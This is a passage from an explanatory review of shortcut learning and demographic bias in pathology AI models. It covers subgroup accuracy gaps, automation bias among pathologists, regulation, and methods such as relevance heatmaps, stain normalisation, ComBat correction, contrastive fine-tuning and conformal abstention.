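EAGLE's accuracy in Boston varied widely between patient groups, which can't be seen from its average score. The AUROC was above 0.80 in most ancestry groups but only 0.68 in Asian patients (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78). It was 0.66 for the 100 samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. DeepGEM scored 0.52 in Asian patients, barely better than chance, although its developers had trained it on data from patients in China.

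Rakaee and colleagues tested whether the high mutation rate among Asian patients explained the lower AUROC for this group. In samples with matching mutation rates, the AUROC was still 0.67 for Asian patients, compared with 0.83 for European patients. They suggest the Asian patients' tumours may look different in ways the training data did not cover.

Another possible explanation is that EAGLE partly detects the kind of tumour that non-smokers get. EGFR mutations are most common in people who have never smoked, and so are some of the alterations behind EAGLE's false positives. Relying on tumour type in this way would make EAGLE perform well where most unmutated tumours come from smokers, and worse where many come from non-smokers. Scoring EAGLE separately in smokers and non-smokers would test this. The paper reports results for Asian patients and pleural samples separately, so it is also possible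 that more of the Asian patients had pleural samples.

All the patients in this comparison came from one institution's cohort, so differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the gap. That explanation is harder to rule out in studies that pool many hospitals, because a patient's group and hospital are often linked.

In December 2025, Shih-Yen Lin, Pei-Chen Tsai and colleagues published the best-known of the pooled studies, *Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems*. They tested four pathology models on slides from many institutions, covering 20 types of cancer. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, Caruso's account of the work for Harvard Medical School, reports that accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes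 of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients. The 29% figure does not measure how large the differences were.

The researchers propose three causes. Some groups had fewer slides in the training data, although gaps sometimes appeared even when the numbers were similar. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models have more examples of them to learn from in those groups. The models may also rely on a correlated-biology shortcut, using traces of particular mutations as a sign of the cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer.

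Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the study, says that the models extract demographic information from slides and rely on it for diagnosis. As with hospital signatures, these are separate claims, and unequal accuracy proves neither. A model that extracted no information about age could still be less accurate for younger women if their breast cancers were harder to classify.

Some of the demographic information is in the tissue, such as the signs of age in skin. Some may also come from the hospital's stain, as seems to have happened when Howard and colleagues' networks predicted ancestry from breast cancer slides. Caruso's three causes do not include the hospital, but it would be worth ruling out because the two sources call for different remedies. Removing the hospital signature should reduce the gap if a model uses the stain as a stand-in for ancestry, but it won't if the tumours themselves differ.

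The Harvard team's remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some images similar embeddings and others different ones. FAIR-Path emphasises differences between types of cancer and plays down differences between demographic groups, so two tumours of the same type should have similar embeddings whoever the patients were. Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which sounds more like a best case than an average. The gap could also shrink because accuracy fell for the other groups, so each group's accuracy before and after training is needed to tell whether the group that was worse off benefited.

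Earlier work had found similar gaps. In 2024, Vaidya, Chen and colleagues published *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers reduce bias in pathology AI algorithms using foundation models*, standard models performed differently depending on patients' race, age and type of insurance, and larger foundation models partly reduced the differences. Insurance can't directly alter a tumour's appearance, so its link with accuracy must have another explanation, such as which hospital a patient attends or how advanced the cancer is at diagnosis.

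Case mix may matter as much as demographics. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, another recent review, points out that training slides often come from large academic centres, whose patients and diseases may differ from those at community hospitals.

### How well pathologists catch a model's mistakes

Developers often propose that a pathologist check the model's output. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how well this works by asking 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

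Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with a model's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had trained the model on one of their three image collections, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images.

With the model, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Experts followed the model from the wrong side to the correct one in 29 cases, but from the correct side to the wrong one in 38.

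Those 38 cases are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, and the study uses this figure as its rate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. The 560 include estimates for which the model was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement must be higher than 7%. But people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change their minds without any help. No group repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the model's advice.

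Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The average error in the 38 cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. In their final answers, the experts gave the model's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first judgement (0.44 against 0.55), and more experienced experts relied on the model less.

A larger trial found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung cases with and without the PulmoFoundation model. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with the model, 477 (9.1%) corrected a mistake the pathologist had made without it. Only 12 (0.2%) went from right to wrong because the pathologist adopted the model's error.

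The difference from Rosbach and colleagues' 7% probably has much to do with how often each model was wrong, because a model that rarely errs has few chances to mislead. In the lung trial, the assisted diagnosis matched the model's mistake in 93 cases, and in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Human review is a weak safeguard against a model's errors when pathologists find the same cases difficult.

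In both studies, the experts could check the model against what they saw on the slide, which they usually can't do when a model predicts a mutation. A pathologist reviewing an EGFR prediction can notice that the sample is mostly blood or that part of it comes from another patient, and Campanella and colleagues think this kind of review could substantially reduce EAGLE's errors. But if the model gives a high score to a tumour that looks EGFR-mutated but isn't, the pathologist will probably find the prediction convincing.

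### Regulation and reports of harm

Regulators approve a product for a stated use. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Paige Prostate to detect cancer in prostate needle biopsies, as Irmakci and colleagues note, and that approval does not extend to other specimens. The FDA's rule for this kind of software requires analytical and clinical studies of its performance, and training cases that represent the conditions in which it will be used, including different sites, slide preparation and patients. The European Union's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices requires manufacturers to demonstrate analytical and clinical performance and to keep collecting evidence after release. Both systems also require manufacturers to report serious incidents.

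These requirements address technical shortcuts better than they address reliance on correlated biological features, which testing at several sites may not expose. If a model that predicts BRAF mutations relies on microsatellite instability (MSI), monitoring after release would catch this only if someone compared its predictions with sequencing results separately for tumours with and without MSI.

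Public records of harm are easy to misread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and uses AI to classify it. Its entry on the Harvard study, *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), is labelled an "AI incident" involving physical injury, but it is based on news reports about the research and identifies no injured patient. The monitor's classifications of those reports conflict, and some label the bias only a hazard because the articles mention no actual harm. The entry on the University of Warwick study, *AI Cancer Pathology Tools Risk Unreliable Diagnoses Due to Shortcut Learning*, is labelled a hazard and states that no harm has been reported.

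Neither the two entries nor the clinical studies document a patient harmed by a pathology model's shortcut. This is only mildly reassuring, because EAGLE's trial was silent, so its errors could not have hurt anyone, and most of the other biomarker models have run only on stored slides. Harm would also be hard to trace. If a model in routine use missed a mutation and the patient never had a molecular test, nobody would know the prediction was wrong. If a later test revealed the error, the hospital would still need a separate investigation to find out whether a shortcut had caused it.

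## Other tests for shortcuts, and methods that reduce them

Separating training and test data by hospital and stratifying by other biomarkers can expose a shortcut, but both use only the model's scores. Other tests trace a prediction back to parts of the image, or change the image to check whether the prediction changes.

### Heatmaps of relevance

STAMP's heatmaps show which tiles influenced a prediction. Relevance maps do the same for individual pixels. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards. If a unit *j* in one layer has relevance *Rⱼ*, the units that feed into it share that relevance in proportion to their contributions. In its basic form, the relevance of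 unit *i* is

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ ( *zᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *zₖⱼ* ) *Rⱼ*

where *zᵢⱼ* is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. Repeating this down to the first layer gives every pixel a share of the score.

Hägele and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumour in melanoma, breast and lung slides from TCGA. Heatmaps showed that the networks based their predictions mostly on cell nuclei and the material around them, which a pathologist would also look at. They then added an artificial flaw to the images of one class, so that a network could use it to predict the label. A heatmap of a single affected image was enough to reveal the problem, even when the flaw was very small. Testing on more images with the same flaw would not have revealed it, because the network would have scored well.

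A heatmap that highlights pen marks, blank glass or the edge of the image suggests a shortcut. Highlighted tumour cells do not rule one out, because the heatmap shows which areas influenced the network's output but not which property of those areas it used. If a network recognises one hospital by the purple of its haematoxylin, the heatmap will highlight nuclei, where haematoxylin collects, and a pathologist may conclude that the network has learned the shape of the nuclei. Hägele and colleagues lay their heatmaps over grey copies of the slides, which makes the highlighting easier to see but hides the stain's colour.

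Foundation models need a slightly different technique because they produce embeddings, not diagnoses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used one that shows which pairs of features make two images' embeddings similar. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) The team applied the technique to PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, and found that the model matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on them.

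A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from one source correctly, but that source had no COVID-19 cases. In the other source, which had both positive and negative X-rays, it misclassified 40% of the negative images as positive. Heatmaps revealed the cause, printed text in the images, without anyone having to sort the images by source. This was not a pathology model, though, and printed text is much easier to see on a heatmap than a stain.

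### Changing the stain and keeping the tissue

Researchers can test whether a model responds to the stain by changing the stain without changing the tissue. The scanner experiments described earlier changed only the scanner, while the public PLISM dataset varies both. To make it, researchers cut adjacent sections from a block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them with 13 H&E protocols and scanned each on seven machines, producing 91 slide images. A model unaffected by stain and scanner should give matching areas nearly the same score in every image. However, adjacent sections don't contain exactly the same cells, so some of the variation in scores between stains comes from real differences in the tissue.

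Recolouring slides with software is cheaper and keeps every cell in place. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate measured staining conditions, so any change in performance can be linked to a known change in the stain. They tested 306 MSI classifiers on the original slides and under four simulated conditions. AUROCs on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 and correlated only weakly with the robustness measure (−0.28). Choosing the classifier with the best AUROC therefore doesn't reliably select one that tolerates a new stain.

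Other benchmarks alter more than colour. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models with eleven kinds of image change that might occur in practice. The foundation models were more robust than older networks, but mid-sized ones matched or outperformed larger ones.

As in the scanner experiments, a changed score may reflect a side effect rather than a learned shortcut, but the direction of the change can help distinguish them. In the two-hospital example, 80% of tumours at Hospital A are positive, so if the combined model has learned the shortcut, recolouring a slide from Hospital B with A's tint should raise the model's score, and recolouring a slide from A with B's tint should lower it. With only two hospitals, a side effect would match this pattern half the time by chance, so the test is more convincing with many hospitals whose positive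 rates differ.

An unchanged score can also be misleading. Recolouring does not alter section thickness, focus or most compression marks, so a model that recognises the hospital by texture can still pass the test. Researchers also need to compare individual scores, because these can shift without changing the AUROC.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an input from which a model should not be able to predict the label. Bussola and colleagues' randomly labelled patients are one example, and tiles of blank glass from the edges of the slides are another. Blank glass contains no tumour, so if a classifier trained on these tiles has an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new patients, something else in the images predicts the label. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5 when measured within each hospital, the classifier was probably recognising the hospital.

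A test on blank glass can miss stain differences, the most commonly suspected shortcut, because blank glass has almost no stain on it. Connective tissue from outside the tumour does take up stain, but tumours can change the tissue around them, so a good score there might reflect real biology. A positive result from either control shows only that a shortcut was available, and researchers still have to test a particular model to find out whether it uses it.

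### Balancing the training data

The simplest remedy is to choose training slides so that the hospital no longer predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, hospital A has 800 positive and 200 negative slides, and hospital B has the reverse. Keeping 200 positive and 200 negative slides from each hospital removes the association but discards 1,200 of the 2,000 slides. Giving the rarer slides more weight in training uses all the slides, but the model then depends heavily on A's 200 negatives and B's 200 positives.

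Balancing the training set is also one of the few remedies that can work when biomarkers are correlated. In the invented colorectal example, only 40 of the 1,000 patients had a BRAF mutation without MSI, so a fully balanced set would have 160 patients, 40 for each combination of BRAF and MSI status. With several biomarkers to balance, some combinations would have no patients.

Adding more varied slides is less wasteful. In the study of soft-tissue tumours mentioned earlier, a few slides with different stains were enough to help. But variety alone does not remove an association. If a third hospital with a new stain contributed mostly positive cases, the model could learn to use that stain's tint as another cue.

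### Correcting or varying the colours

Stain normalisation changes the image before it reaches the model. Macenko's method, one of the most widely used, estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains and redraws the pixel with the two stain colours of a reference slide. Howard and colleagues showed that networks could still identify the hospital after several kinds of normalisation, and the same is true of newer extractors. In *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* (2024), Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues predicted the hospital from CTransPath embeddings of colon cancer slides with an AUROC of 0.970, which Macenko's method lowered only to 0.969.

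The choice of normalisation method matters more when hospital and label are strongly linked. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* trained classifiers on Camelyon16 slides with increasingly strong links between the two. At the strongest setting, several foundation models had AUROCs near 0 after normalisation by Reinhard's method, while classifiers did better with Macenko's method. An AUROC near 0 means that a classifier ranks nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, as would happen if it detected only the hospital and the link were reversed in the test set.

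Normalisation can also remove useful information. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) measured how strongly embeddings grouped tiles by slide and by disease. Normalisation weakened slide grouping by 5.5% to 20.5%, depending on the model, and also weakened disease grouping, though less. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* warns that the result often depends on the reference slide, and that unusual stains can lead to over-correction and damage the tissue's visible structure.

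Colour augmentation instead changes the colours of training images at random. The same tumour may appear pink in one round and purple in the next, so a particular tint stops being a reliable cue. The method needs no reference slide, but the model learns to ignore only the kinds of variation that the developers included. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) applied strong augmentation while training a small add-on to a foundation model. The adapted embeddings showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from.

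### Training against hospital prediction

Adversarial training changes what the network learns. In the standard version, published by Ganin and colleagues in 2016, two classifiers share one embedding. The first predicts the medical label and the second predicts the hospital. Training adjusts the second classifier to be as accurate as possible, while adjusting the embedding to help the first and hinder the second. If *f* is the network that produces the embedding, *y* the label classifier and *d* the hospital classifier, the objective is

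min over *f*, *y* · max over *d* : *L*(label) − *λ* *L*(hospital)

Each *L* is a loss, which is higher when the predictions are worse. *λ* sets how much weight training gives to hiding which hospital an image came from.

The two-hospital example shows why *λ* is hard to choose. Suppose that the network can keep A's tint and the biological sign in its embedding, keep only the sign, or keep neither. These are the lowest average losses that the classifiers could then achieve, using the usual logarithmic loss, for which a coin-flip guess scores 0.693:

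| What the embedding keeps | Label loss | Hospital loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tint and biological sign | 0.374 | 0 |
| Biological sign only | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| Neither | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If *λ* is below about 0.2, the network does best by keeping the tint, because this improves the label predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. Between 0.2 and 2.9, it does best by keeping only the biological sign, as intended. Above 2.9, it does best by discarding everything, because the sign is more common at A and so partly indicates the hospital, and the penalty for keeping it outweighs the improvement in label predictions.

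Developers can't calculate these limits for a real dataset, so they have to find *λ* by trial and error. They also need to check the result with a new hospital classifier, trained after the embedding is fixed, because the one used in training may have failed only because the embedding kept changing. The method also needs hospital labels, and developers usually apply it to one medical task at a time, so they have to train again for each new biomarker.

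### ComBat

Batch correction works on embeddings that already exist. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where measurements from different laboratories often differ in systematic ways. It treats each number in the embedding separately. For number *g* in tile *j* from hospital *i*, it assumes that

*Y* = *α* + *γ* + *δε*

where *α* is the average of that number over all hospitals, *γ* is the hospital's shift, *δ* is its effect on the spread, and *ε* is the remaining variation between tiles. After estimating the first three, ComBat replaces *Y* with

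*Y*\* = (*Y* − *α* − *γ*) / *δ* + *α*

Suppose a number averages 5 overall, but one hospital's tiles average 7 and have twice the usual spread. ComBat would change a value of 9 from that hospital to (9 − 7)/2 + 5 = 6. To reduce the effect of noise, it also pulls its estimates of each number's average and spread at a hospital towards the values typical for that hospital.

Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to colon and stomach cancer slides from TCGA. These are their mean AUROCs for colon cancer with CTransPath embeddings:

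| Predicted feature | Before ComBat | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.970 | 0.580 |
| Race | 0.835 | 0.471 |
| BRAF mutation | 0.728 | 0.741 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.686 | 0.680 |
| MSI | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| RNF43 mutation | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| KRAS mutation | 0.598 | 0.521 |

After ComBat, race, which varied strongly between hospitals, could no longer be predicted. BRAF mutations and MSI, which did not vary significantly between hospitals, stayed as predictable as before. This is what we would expect if ComBat removed the hospital signature and left the biology. RNF43 and KRAS became less predictable, but not to a statistically significant degree, though RNF43 had also become unpredictable when Howard and colleagues kept hospitals apart.

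ComBat worked less well with an extractor trained on everyday photographs, where the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell only from 0.961 to 0.887. Murchan and colleagues suspect that the hospital signature lay in relationships between the extractor's numbers. If two numbers rise together at one hospital and move in opposite directions at another, a classifier can tell the hospitals apart even when each number has the same average and spread at both.

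Even if a prediction still works after ComBat, it may not work on another dataset. With a third extractor, the AUROC for TP53 after correction was 0.675 in TCGA but 0.500 on 104 patients from CPTAC, where it was no better than chance with or without ComBat. With ComBat, the external AUROC went from 0.853 to 0.815 for MSI and from 0.622 to 0.691 for BRAF, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say whether ComBat helped or harmed either.

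Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat under harder conditions. They took slides from two hospitals in each of four datasets and built training sets in which the link between hospital and label ranged from absent to complete. The test sets had no such link, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy as the link in training grew stronger. They summarised each classifier by its average accuracy over the range.

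ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, pooling method and dataset, and raised it in 14. The average change was a loss of 0.63 percentage points, but individual changes varied widely. On Camelyon16, ComBat raised the score in 9 of 12 cases, in one of them from 66.2 to 74.0. On TCGA breast cancer, it lowered the score in 11 of 12, at worst from 85.7 to 77.2. The score also falls if the correction removes information about the tumour, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied more on the hospital.

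Kömen and colleagues, who created PathoROB, had more success with corrections of this kind. They found that correcting the embeddings and choosing more robust models considerably reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. BIFOLD points out that these corrections are easy to try because they do not require retraining the foundation model. PathoROB involves classifying single tiles, while Carretero and colleagues classified whole slides, which may partly explain the different results. Because the benefit varies so much between datasets, a developer would have to measure it on the task in question.

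### A hospital with only positive cases

Every method that removes hospital information has trouble when hospital and disease are correlated. For example, an embedding might contain a number that is unaffected by the stain and averages 10 in positive tumours and 6 in negative ones. Hospital A contributed 100 slides, all positive, and Hospital B contributed 50 positive and 50 negative.

| Group | Average before correction | Average after correction |
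|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 10 | 9 |
| B, positive | 10 | 11 |
| B, negative | 6 | 7 |

A's slides average 10, B's average 8 and the overall average is 9. ComBat treats these differences as hospital effects so, leaving aside its adjustment for spread, it subtracts 1 from every slide at A and adds 1 to every slide at B. Positive tumours from A now lie halfway between B's positive and negative ones. The correction has removed real biology and created a difference between the hospitals that did not exist before.

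Giving ComBat each slide's biomarker status would solve this problem. It would then compare A's positives with B's positives and leave them unchanged, because both average 10. But developers can do this only for training data, because the biomarker status of new patients is unknown.

If B had contributed only negative cases, the averages would be 10 at A and 6 at B, and even with the labels we could not tell whether the difference came from the disease, the stain or both. Adversarial training would not solve this, because removing information about the hospital from the embedding would also remove information about the disease. Some negative slides from A would settle the question, but thousands more slides of the same kind would not. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology*, a review, notes more generally that technical and biological variation are hard to tell apart, and that removing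 all the technical variation is rarely feasible in studies with several sites.

### Learning from the same tissue prepared in different ways

Images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners avoid most of this difficulty. The biology is almost identical in each version, so the differences must come mainly from preparation. Carloni and colleagues used such images to reduce the scanner sensitivity they had found. They added a small network between the foundation model and the EGFR classifier, and trained it to give the same specimen similar embeddings on different scanners. FAIR-Path applies the same contrastive principle to demographic groups.

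*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which adapts the foundation model itself and so is not tied to one biomarker. At each step, the training program takes 900 locations from two versions of the PLISM tissue, for example one pink and one purple. For each pink tile, the model has to find the purple tile from the same location among all 900. In simplified form, the loss for location *i* is

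*L* = −log [ exp(*sᵢᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*/*τ*) ]

where *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between pink tile *i* and purple tile *j*, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest candidates. All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the tint can't help the model to choose between them. It has to use the tissue.

SPECTRA trains add-ons amounting to less than 5% of the model's parameters. It raised the average PathoROB robustness index of each of the seven models tested. Phikon-v2 improved the most, from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 the least, from 0.861 to 0.909. The developers concede that these gains are somewhat inflated because they used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks from CPTAC is stronger evidence, and it rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

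However, on a set of TCGA tiles, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost either a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores or useful biological information, and the experiments can't show which. It would help to repeat the comparison with classifiers tested on hospitals that weren't in their training data, because losing a hospital shortcut should not lower scores there. Calibration also worsened for four of the seven models. Because the different stains were on adjacent sections, training may have taught the models to ignore some real differences between neighbouring cells.

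Before Waiv's fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles grouped by hospital, regardless of whether the tile contained tumour. Afterwards they grouped by whether the tile contained tumour, regardless of hospital, although *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. The older Phikon improved much less on the same tiles, with its score rising from 0.011 to 0.244, so its embeddings were still grouped mainly by hospital. Waiv has released two of the adapted models but, according to the SPECTRA paper, had not published the training method by September 2026, so other groups cannot reproduce it.

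Distillation is another method, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the embeddings of a larger one. In Waiv's tests, H0-mini, which was distilled from H-Optimus-0, has an average PathoROB index of 0.814, compared with 0.811 for H-Optimus-0. In this case, the smaller model was about as robust as the larger one. Fine-tuning raised the index to 0.868 for H0-mini and 0.917 for H-Optimus-0.

### Letting the model decline to answer

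A model can also pass difficult cases to a pathologist. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built TRUECAM, which does this for the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It adds three components to an existing model: one measures how much a slide differs from the training data, another discards ambiguous tiles, and conformal prediction determines whether the evidence is strong enough for a single answer.

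Conformal prediction needs a set of patients with known diagnoses who were not used for training. In its usual form, developers calculate the model's error for each of these patients as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. To allow a 5% error rate with 99 patients, they take the 95th smallest error. If that value is 0.7, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3 for each new patient. A patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis. A patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, so a pathologist decides.

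With an older network and a 5% limit, TRUECAM declined to classify about 15 patients in the TCGA test set and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4. Foundation models made fewer errors to begin with, and TRUECAM abstained less often with them. TRUECAM also reliably recognised slides of other cancers, which the original models often classified as one of the two lung cancers.

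Abstaining helps with unfamiliar slides and borderline cases, but a shortcut often makes a model confident. If Hospital A starts to receive mostly negative patients, its slides will still have the familiar tint, and the combined model will still give many of them high scores. These slides don't look unusual, so they won't trigger an abstention. The 5% limit no longer holds either, because it depends on new patients resembling those used to set the threshold.

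Even when that assumption is true, the limit applies to all patients together. In the invented colorectal example, a model could confidently miss all 40 patients who had a BRAF mutation without MSI and still stay within a 5% limit for the 1,000 patients, provided it made no more than 10 other errors. A separate threshold for microsatellite-stable tumours would not be enough, since 40 of those 800 patients is exactly 5%. The developers would have to apply the limit separately to stable tumours with and without the mutation. A model that detected only MSI could not tell these two groups apart, so it would have to abstain on every stable tumour, which would make it much less useful but would reveal the problem.

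### What authors have to report

Readers can judge the risk of a shortcut only if authors describe where the slides came from. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, lists the number and location of the centres, the characteristics of the patients from each data source, and performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. Authors who examined how performance varied between hospitals should report that too. STARD-AI, a 2025 reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers the origin and handling of the data, how researchers divided the data for training and testing, and possible bias between groups of patients.

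Both are reporting checklists, so they do not require any particular test. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors need to report variation between hospitals only if they examined it, and the checklist's example of a key subgroup is sociodemographic. A paper on a BRAF model could therefore follow the checklist without reporting the model's sensitivity in microsatellite-stable tumours.
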